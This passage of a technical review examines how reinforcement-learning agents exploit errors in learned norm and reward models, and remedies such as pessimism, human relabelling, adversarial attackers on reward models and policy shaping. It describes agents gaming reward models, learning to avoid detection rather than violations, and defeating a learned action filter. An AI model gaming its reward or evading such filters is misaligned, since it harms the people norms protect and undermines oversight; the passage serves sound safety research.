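Much recent work on pessimism deals with uncertainty about something other than norms. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to satisfy its safety constraints in every one of a set of sampled models of the environment's dynamics. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds an uncertainty penalty directly to the cost function. This looks like a pessimistic norm score, but the penalty reflects uncertainty about where an action leads. Either method could keep a delivery robot from skidding into a garden, but neither addresses the case where the robot knows exactly where it is going and its norm model wrongly rates the route as acceptable.

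Other methods use pessimistic estimates of the task reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reviews rules for combining scores from an ensemble of reward models, including taking the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. These rules help when a violation scores well only because a reward model overrates it. Going through the garden really is faster, so every model in the ensemble would correctly give it a high score. RAD, a successor to HC-RLHF that Chittepu and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper on inference-time alignment, replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. This makes it harder for a good average to mask a few very costly responses, but it doesn't help with responses whose cost the model underestimates.

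A smaller group of methods is pessimistic about the cost or constraint. Some learn the constraint from demonstrations by experts who obey it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that averaging over plausible constraints does not guarantee a result as strict as the true constraint. In its method, the designer chooses a confidence level, and the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint at the same confidence level. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) does not infer a constraint, partly because such inferences are ambiguous and hard to calibrate. It trains a classifier to recognise states unlike those in the demonstrations and caps the estimated value of every action in those states. The cap is in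 effect a penalty on task value for distance from the demonstrations.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the worst-member rule to four learned critics that predict future cost, and uses the result to screen actions after training. The paper describes the rule as a heuristic that makes underestimates less likely in uncertain states, but does not guarantee this.

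*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) comes closest to the theory. Its costs come from users' edits to a language model's drafts rather than from norm judgements, but the construction would carry over. It fits a cost function to the observed costs, forms a *confidence set* of plausible cost functions around it, and derives a pessimistic estimate from the set. The set contains every function in the chosen class that fits the data well enough, whereas an ensemble of five networks contains only five functions, which may all extrapolate alike. This matters for the second act in the worked example, crossing the garden. If no recording shows a garden crossing and the class is flexible, some function in the set will give that act a cost of 1, even though all five networks give it about 0.06.

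If the function class is flexible, then for any harmless act missing from the data, it contains a function that fits the data but labels that act a violation. The designer therefore has to restrict the class, which also limits the errors that pessimism can catch. The theory also assumes that the class contains the true cost function. With neural networks, searching through every function that fits the data is infeasible, so practical systems use a handful of trained copies instead.

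## Third view: correct the norm model where the agent exploits it

A pessimistic robot stays out of gardens because nobody has labelled a garden crossing, and on the third view somebody should label one. Limits on optimisation and penalties for uncertainty leave the norm model's mistakes in place, so the robot performs worse for as long as it works. Correcting the model takes some labelling once, and afterwards the robot can optimise freely in that part of the world. In the Jiminy Cricket text games, agents behaved better with an oracle than with a learned classifier, so a better norm model can also help in practice.

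Nobody can list the norm model's errors in advance, but a strongly rewarded agent finds them. In the simplified model of how reward steers an agent, garden crossings made up 0.1% of the robot's behaviour before training and 89% after training at strength $k=3$. People would have to label about 3,000 randomly chosen acts before training for a 95% chance of seeing a crossing, but only two after training for a 99% chance.

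### The loop

1. Train the agent on the task reward together with the current norm model.
2. Collect acts that earned a high task reward and that the norm model accepted.
3. Have people label which of these acts break the true norm.
4. Add the labels to the norm model's training data, retrain it, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the labels raise the estimate for the garden from 0.05 to 0.9. With a penalty weight of $\lambda=10$, the garden is now worth $13-9=4$ points and the pavement is still worth 9.8, so the robot goes back to the pavement. People can also label some flagged acts in the same round, which uncovers false alarms and permits acceptable routes again.

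People have to keep providing labels while the agent learns. Christiano, Leike and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) with agents that learned Atari games and simulated robot movements without seeing the true score. While contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a reward predictor learned from all the comparisons so far, and the agent trained on the predictor's output. For the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons took roughly five hours of human time.

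In one variant, the predictor learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training. On the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent then reached situations those clips didn't cover. A program with access to the true score supplied the comparisons, so the failure came from when the clips were collected, not from mistakes in judging them. A norm model trained once on a fixed set of street scenes is exposed to the same failure.

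Christiano and colleagues chose the clips for labelling on which several copies of the predictor disagreed most, and found that in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. This rule would work poorly for the garden because it would never select an act that all the copies accept. Step 2 of the loop therefore selects by task reward.

### Labelling acts before they happen

The loop has an obvious cost, which is that the robot must cross somebody's garden before anyone can label the crossing. ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoids this by asking people about imagined behaviour. It first learns a model of how the environment works from recorded data. It then searches that model for a sequence of states and actions $\xi$ that maximises

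$$J(\xi)+\omega\log p(\xi),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p$ is the probability of the sequence under the learned model, and $\omega$ sets how realistic the imagined behaviour must be. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model retrains, and the search starts again. ReQueST runs the search with four different versions of $J$:

- **Uncertainty** seeks behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.
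- **High predicted reward** seeks behaviour that the reward model rates as excellent, since some of those ratings will be wrong.
- **Low predicted reward** seeks behaviour that the reward model considers terrible, which supplies examples of unsafe states that ordinary data lack.
- **Novelty** seeks behaviour far from anything labelled so far.

The second of these searches for exploitable errors, but it would need changing to work with a separate norm model. A search for the best norm scores would miss the garden, because its estimate of 0.05 is unremarkable. The search has to maximise task reward over the acts that the norm model accepts, as the robot does.

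The results come from simulated users who always labelled correctly. In the navigation task, ReQueST's reward model at first had the same error as those of the comparison methods, giving high reward for moving up and to the right even past the goal. Its earliest high-reward queries were in the upper right corner, and the error disappeared after the user labelled them neutral. The final reward model detected every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered one, while agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

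This test was designed to favour ReQueST. The comparison methods could ask only about places that an agent reached during training, and the researchers had put the trap where agents rarely went. When the agent started the test where it had started in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse. In the navigation task, removing the high-reward queries did no harm, whereas removing the uncertainty queries did. In a car-racing game, the low-reward queries mattered most. So the experiments support imagined queries in general, but they give little evidence that searching for wrongly high scores adds much to the other three criteria. On a small flat map, the other queries may have exposed the same errors.

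Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent collected apples in a three-dimensional arena, using its own camera to see. It could fall off the edge in one version, and in another it could bump into two blocks whose distance apart encoded its reward. Bumping the blocks represented tampering with its reward signal. Contractors explored for 160 hours to provide training data for the environment model. One contractor then drew curves rating each moment of 500 imagined clips. For a second round, the search produced 100 clips that the reward model rated very high and 100 that it rated very low. The two rounds of feedback took ten hours.

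In the version with the cliff edge, this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning method, and most of the remaining falls happened while contractors were exploring the arena. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. Most of the labour went into the environment model and very little into the labels, so the method suits designers who already have a good simulator. A delivery robot's simulator would have to include convincing gardens. In the car-racing game, users would have struggled to interpret imagined clips that strayed from realistic driving.

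### A replacement for the Safe RLHF cost model

Researchers can also correct a norm model by looking for a pattern in its mistaken verdicts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* does this for the cost model of Safe RLHF, in which a score above zero means harmful. When a user asked how a character in a novel might pick a lock, the cost model gave 0.80 to a response that recommended calling a locksmith. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. The paper attributes both scores to alarming words.

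The paper also identifies the forced ranking of harmless responses as a cause. In its worked example, five responses to a prompt form ten pairs, so ten comparisons compete with five safety labels. If the safer of two harmless responses has a cost of $-0.9$, the other ends up at about $+0.1$ and counts as harmful.

This count doesn't match the loss function, in which every comparison also brings in the safety labels of both responses. The number of label terms therefore grows as fast as the number of comparisons. For a harmless response with cost $C_2$ that annotators repeatedly rank as worse than one with cost $C_1$, setting the derivative to zero gives

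$$\sigma(C_2)=\sigma(C_1-C_2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad C_2=\tfrac12 C_1 .$$

The cost settles at $-0.45$ instead of $+0.1$. Ranking pushes the slightly worse response towards the threshold, but in this example it can't push it across, so the false alarms need another explanation, such as the alarming words.

The replacement is a plain classifier. The researchers retrained the top six layers of Llama 2 7B, an openly available language model, on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. They label a response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user intended. To test the classifier, they gave 1,000 prompts to two language models, one trained with Safe RLHF and one with their method, and had people check the responses that each cost model accepted.

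| Responses from | Cost model | Accepted | Unsafe among accepted | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 | 8.5% |
| Safe RLHF | Replacement | 786 | 72 | 9.2% |
| New method | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 | 5.7% |
| New method | Replacement | 898 | 56 | 6.2% |

The paper describes its method as about eight times more efficient at identifying *unsafe* responses, but the factor of eight in these numbers is the ratio of *safe* responses that the two cost models accept, 714 to 86. The share of violations among accepted responses hardly changes. With the model that accepts more, a strongly rewarded agent would have eight times as many safe responses to choose from and nine times as many violations.

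A second test shows the same pattern. The replacement was trained on the Safe RLHF data and tested on 1,000 further examples. It wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe responses, compared with 422 for the original, but it accepted 8 of 534 unsafe responses, while the original accepted none. The replacement is a much more useful classifier, and nearly all of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms.

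Fewer false alarms may still make the trained language model safer, because more acceptable responses remain available to it. With the original cost model and training objective, people judged 64.0% of the trained model's responses safe. Replacing only the cost model raised this to 75.3%. Replacing only the objective with a fixed penalty that applies whenever the average cost exceeds its limit raised it to 70.3%, and replacing both raised it to 93.6%. The certificate in the paper's title covers the average *learned* cost, so, like HC-RLHF's, it does not bound permitted violations.

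The researchers evaluated their own method, mostly with their own prompts and labelling rules. In one test, on 120 prompts designed to trick a language model into harmful answers, the replacement cost model classified 106 of the new model's responses as safe and 22 of Safe RLHF's. That cost model had also been used to train the new model, so the test couldn't reveal the errors that the new model had learned to exploit. When people compared responses to a broader set of 1,172 prompts, they found the new model's response less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, a real but much smaller advantage. On XSTest, an outside benchmark, the replacement cost model again raised far fewer false alarms.

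The researchers composed or collected the training examples themselves, so none of this work tests the loop of correcting the norm model where an agent exploits it. They corrected mistakes that people had noticed, which tend to be false alarms.

### Training an attacker

A separate agent can hunt for the mistakes that people overlook. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write bad responses that a reward model rates highly. Their targets judged the quality of responses, not compliance with norms, but the method would carry over. The attacker's own reward compares the target model's score $R_1$ with a second reward model's score $R_2$:

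$$R_{\text{attack}}=\begin{cases}R_1-w R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T,\\ R_1-K & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, $w$ is a weight of about 10, and $K$ is a constant large enough that the second case is always worse. The attacker therefore searches for responses that the target scores above ordinary ones and the second model scores very low. With norm models, it would search for high-reward acts that one model classifies as acceptable and another as clearly unacceptable.

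The attack worked on three of the best reward models available at the time. The target model scored the attacker's response higher than an ordinary one, and human judges agreed it was worse, in 100% of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion, and 79% for a Nemotron model with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation.

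Ordinary optimisation was far worse at exposing errors. A language model trained against the same reward models for three times the useful number of steps fooled them in only 18% to 24% of cases. In a related test, many of its responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. This weakens the claim that the agent's own behaviour shows where the errors are, at least for agents of that strength. An attacker finds more errors, but some may be ones that no task reward would lead an agent to exploit.

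Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary response in each pair as better without human review, and trained a new reward model from scratch on the old and new data. Automatic labeling saves human effort, but it relies on the second model being right. For the largest target, people would have agreed with only about four in five of the labels. If the same method were applied to norm models, the first model would learn to repeat the second model's false alarms.

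Language models trained on the corrected reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before their quality fell, but their best performance rose only slightly. The procedure took three times as much computing as standard training. Using more than about 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a related approach in which the reward model guides the search for its own failures, including wrongly high and wrongly low scores.

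### Does the exploitable region shrink or move?

Suppose the norm model wrongly permits ten kinds of violation that earn the robot more than staying on the pavement. The robot settles on the most profitable one, people label it, and the robot moves to the next. If each round corrects only one kind, the robot commits violations on every delivery for ten rounds and stops completely after the tenth correction. An observer who counts violations would see no progress until the end, but one who tracks the robot's reward would see it fall after each correction, because each new violation is less profitable than the last.

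Retraining can also introduce errors. If each correction creates $b$ new profitable errors on average, the expected number of rounds is

$$\frac{10}{1-b}$$

for $b$ below 1. That makes 20 rounds at $b=0.5$ and 100 at $b=0.9$. If $b$ is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite and the exploitable region only moves.

The only direct measurement of this is encouraging. After two rounds of adversarial training, the attack by Bukharin and colleagues no longer succeeded, so the corrections removed errors of the kind it could find faster than they created new ones. But the same attack method both supplied the corrections and tested them. A different attack might have found more errors, and this one could not detect any that both reward models shared. The trained language models also got further before declining, as one would expect if the corrections had removed the errors that were easy to reach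 and left more distant ones.

A designer can at least estimate how much error remains when the loop stops by having people label a random sample of the final agent's acts. Unlike the same check on a reference policy, this one covers the agent that will be deployed. The estimate holds only while the agent, its reward and its surroundings stay the same, because further optimisation can lead the agent to an error in the norm model that the loop didn't uncover.

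### Who labels acts that people judge badly?

Everything so far assumes that people recognise violations, which the readers of the *Goofus and Gallant* sentences did not always do. Random mistakes are manageable. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten would be random and built this into their reward predictor. Their labellers also had trouble with the game Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of it are confusing. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* acknowledges that users may be unable to judge behaviour with very long-term effects, such as managing a public transport system. It suggests methods to help people evaluate complex behaviour, but doesn't test any.

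Another language model is not a safe substitute for human judges. Human judges recognised 83% of the attacks on the smaller Nemotron model, while Llama 405B, a much larger language model, recognised 24%. Part of the gap arises because Llama 405B had to give the same verdict with the responses in either order, but Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the attacks fooled it.

Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because the loop selects for them. Training against a detector can teach an agent to avoid detection instead of the violation. Suppose 5 of 100 garden routes look like public footpaths on camera, so labellers approve them. Over successive rounds, the norm model learns to reject the other 95, and the robot ends up on one of the five. The norm model now has human labels that mark this route as acceptable, and each new round adds more. A pessimistic penalty no longer helps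 because the route is now familiar, but a limit on optimisation would still restrict how often the robot takes it.

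## Fourth view: use the norm model to choose actions, not to train the agent

The robot ended up on one of the five mislabelled routes because it learned from the norm model's outputs. Each crossing that the model classified as acceptable earned full reward, and training made the next crossing more likely. On the fourth view, designers should train the agent on task reward alone and use the norm model only to change which action the agent then takes. This method is called policy shaping.

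### What an agent trained only on the task can't learn

Of the 100 garden routes in the earlier example, the norm model wrongly accepts about two. A robot that pays a penalty for every flagged route learns during training which routes cost nothing, and it has an 87% chance of finding at least one. A robot that trains on task reward alone earns 13 points in every garden, so nothing it learns favours the accepted routes over the others. Suppose that it considers five gardens at random before each delivery. The norm model wrongly accepts at least one of them with probability

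$$1-0.98^5\approx 0.10,$$

so the robot crosses a garden on about one delivery in ten. The first robot, once it has found an accepted route, crosses a garden on every delivery.

This advantage depends on the robot considering few candidates. If it compared all 100 gardens before each delivery, it would find the ones the norm model accepts, just as training does, and the chance would be 87% again. A frozen agent, which no longer learns, still takes the highest-scoring action that the norm model permits. With a deduction of 10 points for flagged routes, the bus queue drops to 6 points while the pavement stays at 10 and the garden at 13, so the agent chooses the garden.

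Policy shaping also lets designers correct the norm model without retraining the agent and use one trained agent under several sets of norms.

### Filters that run during training

Some systems described as policy shaping use the norm model while the agent is still learning. Whether the agent then adapts to the norm model depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens when a filter or a supervisor can replace the action that an agent has chosen. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

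$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum covers all actions, including those that the filter would block, so the filter doesn't appear in the equation. Langlois and Everitt prove that the resulting policy is the one that would be best if there were no filter.

Other algorithms do respond to the filter. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, can use the value of the next action the agent actually carries out. Its values then reflect the filter, so the agent has an incentive to steer towards situations where the filter interferes less. Evolution strategies, which keep the policies that earn the most reward overall, can also favour policies whose actions get past the filter. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

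An agent that ignores the filter when it learns can end up with less reward. Suppose that at a corner the robot can turn left for the pavement, worth 10 points, or right for the bus stop, worth 16 if it pushes through the queue. At the bus stop the filter blocks the push, so the robot has to turn back and finishes with 6 points. A Q-learner keeps turning right because it calculates the value of the bus stop as if the push were allowed. An agent that learns from the actions it carries out learns that turning right is worth 6, so it turns left. But if the filter wrongly allows a higher-scoring route through a nearby garden, this agent will learn to take it.

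Two of the main studies of policy shaping left the norm model on during training, so neither is a clean test of the fourth view. In the 2021 study by Al Nahian and colleagues, the network that estimates values learns from the agent's next action, as in the version of Sarsa that responds to a filter. The Jiminy Cricket agent of Hendrycks and colleagues uses Q-learning, which is guaranteed to find the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action. When flagged actions are almost always blocked, the agent mostly experiences unflagged ones, including violations that the norm model misses.

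### Three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues compared policy shaping with two ways of putting the norm model into the reward. All their agents had the same basic design, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The norm model was the classifier trained on the *Goofus and Gallant* comic strip, which gives each action a raw score $L_{\text{norm}}$ for "normative" and another, $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$, for "non-normative". Three agents used these scores:

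- **GG-pos** learns from $r\times L_{\text{norm}}$, so it earns more for the same step in the task if the classifier approves of it.
- **GG-mix** learns from $r\times(L_{\text{norm}}-L_{\neg\text{norm}})$, so a reward turns into a punishment if the "non-normative" score is the higher one.
- **GG-shaped** learns from $r$ alone, and the classifier only rescales its preferences among the available actions before it draws one.

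A fourth agent learned from task reward with no norm model. Each agent trained five times in each of three small text games, which set up different conflicts between the task and the norms.

| World | Task | Conflict with norms | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Get ready for a team game | None, since neutral actions are enough | GG-pos and GG-shaped chose normative actions about 40% of the time |
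| Superhero | Stop a bank robbery | The violent route is shorter | GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route, GG-shaped did so more often than not, and the task-only agent favoured violence |
| Clerk | Find and stamp forms in a post office | Helping someone costs the agent the reward for a form | GG-shaped helped people fairly often, and the others almost never did |

Superhero World is the only one of the three in which treating others badly earns task reward, and there the agents that learned from the norm scores behaved better than GG-shaped. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the action descriptions. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of every action, and the program gave the classifier one at random at each step. The classifier misclassified some descriptions of peaceful actions, so GG-shaped ranked the same action high at one step and low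 at the next. An agent that learns from the scores sees every description many times in 2,500 training episodes, so the errors probably average out to some extent, whereas each error can directly affect a shaped agent's choice at that step.

Clerk World's apparent support for policy shaping rests on an unfair comparison. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and GG-pos and GG-mix multiply the task reward by the norm score, so they could earn nothing for helping. A weighted sum, which adds the norm score instead, could have rewarded helping, but none of the agents used one. GG-shaped also sacrificed much of its task score to behave well, earning only about 40% of the highest score observed.

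Some of that loss may be unrelated to helping. The researchers list average scores for 36 actions, and the "non-normative" score is higher for only five of them: beating up the informant, and walking north, south, east or west. A clerk has to walk around to find forms, so the classifier may have made it harder for GG-shaped to do its job.

The other errors run in the opposite direction. The classifier rated both annoying one's teammates and shooting the robbers as more normative than not. The gap in favour of shooting (0.035) was wider than the gap in favour of getting the robbers to surrender (0.015). Taking money also scored higher than giving it. These averages can explain why GG-mix questioned the informant instead of beating him, but not why it then avoided shooting, so the individual descriptions probably mattered more.

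In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers trained GG-mix in Superhero World separately with each of three fixed sets of descriptions. With two of the sets, it learned to strongly prefer peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier gave some actions the opposite of their true label, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones. The game, task reward and available actions were the same each time, so the difference in wording alone changed what the agent learned, which is the danger that the fourth view is meant to avoid. The researchers did not run a matching test on GG-shaped, whose choices were also made worse by misjudged descriptions.

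The Playground World result also needs caution. The paper defines a normative action as any action off the shortest path to the goal that doesn't make the agent fail. Taken literally, this includes making fun of other people, so the 40% may include bad conduct.

### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and colleagues tested policy shaping on a much larger scale, in 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s. A language model proposes actions at each step, and a Q-learning network chooses among them. The shaping rule subtracts a fixed $\kappa=10$ from the value of any action whose estimate from the norm model exceeds the threshold $\tau$, which works almost as a ban. The norm model is a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on short everyday scenarios with moral labels. Its input is only the word "I" followed by the action, so "take watch" gets the same estimate whether the watch belongs to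 the player or to a murdered man.

The norm model is weak. It answered 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. When given one immoral action from the games and one that wasn't immoral, it gave the immoral one the higher estimate 72.5% of the time. The researchers set $\tau$ at 0.39, where the model wrongly flags 10% of the actions that aren't immoral.

For comparison, they trained agents with reward shaping, which subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the norm model flags an action. They ran both methods again with an oracle based on their own annotations of the games. The immorality score adds up the severity, from 1 to 3, of each harmful act towards others in an episode. Completion is the share of the available game score that the agent earned.

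| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No norm model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping, learned model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, learned model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Policy shaping with the learned model reduced immorality by 39%, with almost no loss in task performance. The text of the paper mistakenly gives 64%, which probably comes from dividing the reduction, 1.23, by the shaped agent's score of 1.90 instead of the original 3.13. The same error seems to occur elsewhere in the paper, where a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 is given as 34% instead of 26%. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games according to the table of individual games, though the text gives 23. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction. In the other 23, immorality fell by about a quarter.

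The oracle results let us estimate how many violations come from model error and how many from a weak penalty. By the annotators' standard, the oracle makes no errors. Under policy shaping, it leaves an immorality score of 0.13, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to situations the agent couldn't avoid. Under reward shaping, it leaves 1.26, so the additional 1.13 comes from violations that the oracle flagged but a penalty of 0.5 didn't prevent. Replacing the oracle with the learned model adds another 0.89. By this count, model error causes about 40% of the immorality that remains under learned reward shaping, and the weak penalty causes a little over half.

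The answer changes if we strengthen the penalty first. Switching from learned reward shaping to learned policy shaping removes only 0.25, and then switching to the oracle removes 1.77. Model error therefore accounts for between 0.89 and 1.77 of the 2.15, and the weak penalty for between 0.25 and 1.13. These ranges are wide because the effect of each remedy depends on the other: a near-ban removes over four times as much immorality with an accurate norm model as with the learned one. Under learned policy shaping, task rewards can rarely outweigh the penalty, so nearly all of the remaining 1.90 comes from the norm model's errors.

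These estimates are rough. Reward shaping works only after the agent has tried an action and been penalized for it, so incomplete learning may explain some of the violations attributed here to a weak penalty.

The games are also a weaker test of the norm model than the topic requires. An agent that used an untrained network to choose among the same kind of candidates scored 2.75 for immorality, close to the 3.13 of the agent trained on task reward. Most of the harmful acts therefore seem to happen by chance rather than because the reward encourages them. The 1.77 figure counts all errors, whether or not a strongly rewarded agent would benefit from them.

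Using the norm model's estimate without a threshold raised immorality to 2.42 and lowered completion to 3.08%. With $\kappa=10$, a meaningless difference of 0.1 between the estimates for two harmless actions becomes a full point, which can easily decide the choice. Policy shaping also judges an action before its consequences occur, a weakness that no threshold removes. Reward shaping can take the consequences into account, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two.

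### How reliable is the oracle?

The annotators of Jiminy Cricket labelled lines of source code, so breaking into a house counts as bad whatever has happened in the story. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) checked these labels with crowd workers, who read 210 labelled moments with the 15 turns before each. The workers considered 81% of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the annotators on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, and on the exact label, including its severity, only 24% of the time. An agent with an immorality score of 0.13 complies almost perfectly with the annotators' labels, but other people would dispute many of those labels.

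Ammanabrolu and colleagues also built GALAD, an agent that uses a norm model even earlier, when it generates candidate actions. A small language model learns to propose actions from recordings of people and expert programs playing other games. Delphi, a much larger model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, estimates how likely each recorded action is to be bad. Each action's weight in training is proportional to $1-P(\text{bad})$, so an action that is 90% likely to be bad counts for a tenth as much as a clearly harmless one. A Q-learning agent then chooses from the proposals and never receives a norm score.

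The paper reports 25% less harmful behaviour than strong earlier methods, with 4% better task performance. Running Delphi only on the recordings also avoids running a model with 11 billion parameters at every step of play. But the weighting makes bad proposals rarer without excluding them, and a violation that Delphi wrongly accepts keeps its full weight. If a bad proposal appears on the list and earns a high reward, Q-learning will favour it.

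### A frozen agent in the MACHIAVELLI games

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, came closer to what the fourth view proposes. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which annotators have marked choices that involve killing, deception, stealing and other violations. For each of ten games, they trained an agent to earn points and then froze it. Only afterwards did they mix its preferences with those of a norm model:

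$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{task}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{norm}}(a).$$

$P_{\text{task}}$ gives the frozen agent's probabilities for the available actions, and $P_{\text{norm}}$ gives higher probability to actions that the classifier labels innocent. At $\alpha=0$ the agent plays only for points, and at $\alpha=1$ only the classifier's output determines which action it takes.

The classifiers, one for each attribute, had an average accuracy of 88.8% and detected 89.6% of the actions that had the attribute. But they also raised many false alarms, so their average F1 score, which combines the share of violations detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 24.4%. For killing, about one alarm in nine was correct, judging by the published scores. Killings are so rare among the choices that a classifier that never raised an alarm would be about 99% accurate, while the study's classifier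 was 92.5% accurate.

The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to a random agent. The third row is an earlier agent with an "artificial conscience", a norm model that lowers the values of harmful actions during training.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Task reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
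| Frozen, $\alpha=0.2$ | 19.2 | 106 |
| Frozen, $\alpha=0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 |
| Frozen, $\alpha=1$ | 11.9 | 95 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behavior than training with a conscience. This is true at the stronger settings, but the agent earns far fewer points. With $\alpha=1$, it earns no more than an agent that acts at random. The fairest comparison is at $\alpha=0.2$, where the frozen agent commits as many violations as the agent with a conscience and earns 8.5 fewer points. So in these games, using a norm model during training gave the better trade-off.

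The mixing rule probably causes much of the loss. At $\alpha=0.2$, the classifier selects one action in five regardless of points, diverting the agent even in scenes where no action breaks a norm. A rule that intervened only when the classifier flagged an action would disrupt the agent's play less, although with these classifiers most interventions would still be mistakes.

The totals also understate what shaping can do, because they average over agents that were each shaped to avoid only one kind of violation. The effect on the targeted kind was larger. Killing fell from 162 for the task-only agent to 101 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 50 at $\alpha=1$, compared with 30 for the oracle. The gap to the oracle was widest for unfairness (90 compared with 23), which also had the least accurate classifier, at 67%. The physical harm figures are unreliable, because they are 85 and 62 at the two settings in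 the main results but 104 and 91 in the significance tests.

The choice of games exaggerates how much task reward encourages violations in general. The benchmark's creators chose its 30 test games because agents trained for points behaved badly in them, and a critic on an online forum has objected that calling this a test set is misleading. From these, Mujtaba and colleagues took the ten games that best covered different violations. The rise from 100 to 162 is therefore weak evidence about the other 104 games, though games where scoring points tends to involve harm are a sensible place to test a remedy.

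None of this directly tests the fourth view's central claim, that an agent trained without norm scores exploits their errors less. The frozen agent and the agent with a conscience used different classifiers and different rules for combining the signals. A direct test would use the same norm model and the same rule for two agents, starting during training for one and only after training for the other, and count the violations that the norm model accepted.

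The study showed that using a norm model to choose actions can make behaviour worse as well as better. When the researchers reversed the classifier and applied it to the agent trained with a conscience, killing rose from 102 to 163 at $\alpha=0.8$, about the level of the task-only agent. With a frozen task-only agent, an attacker wouldn't need to reverse the norm model, because switching it off restores the agent's original behaviour.

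### Written rules and learned norms together

Designers can also limit direct control over actions to norms they can write down. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) divides norms into two groups. Written rules cover safety and law, and if the agent chooses an action they forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted one. A model trained on recordings of human behaviour covers social norms, which the agent may break, but doing so incurs a penalty.

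The price depends on a *reputation* $w$ between 0 and 1. A serious breach sets it to 0, and good conduct restores it gradually:

$$w_{t+1}=\min\big\{w_t+f\,(e^{w_t}-1)+0.001,\ \delta_t\big\}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is 1 if the latest action followed all the norms and lower if it didn't, and $f$ sets how quickly $w$ recovers after a violation. Recovery from 0 takes 4 good actions at $f=10$ and 45 at $f=0.1$. The system multiplies positive rewards by $w$ and makes negative rewards up to twice as bad. HAVA therefore fits the fourth view only partly. The written rules act on the agent's choices, but the agent learns from the learned model's scores, and that model is the part most likely to contain errors.

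A small grid world shows how forgiveness affects behaviour. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, and the social norm is to keep off the lawn. With $f=10$, the route that crosses the most lawn is worth 86 points, one that crosses less is worth 76, and the route around the lawn is worth 67, so the agent walks on the grass and recovers its reputation before the reward arrives. The route around the lawn becomes the best one only when $f$ is 1.2 or lower. Crossing the lawn is penalised in this example, and a longer memory of violations is enough to prevent it.

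The second test was a simulated road junction, where a car received more reward for driving faster. The written rules set a speed limit and determined who had priority. The norm model was learned from simulated drivers and predicted a normal range of speeds. With the written rules alone, the car accelerated aggressively and crossed in about 150 time steps, while the simulated drivers took between 217 and 225. With the learned norms alone, it accelerated normally but didn't give way at the junction, and took about 160 steps. With both and slow forgiveness, it took 225 steps on average, and its speeds showed no statistically significant difference from the drivers' speeds.

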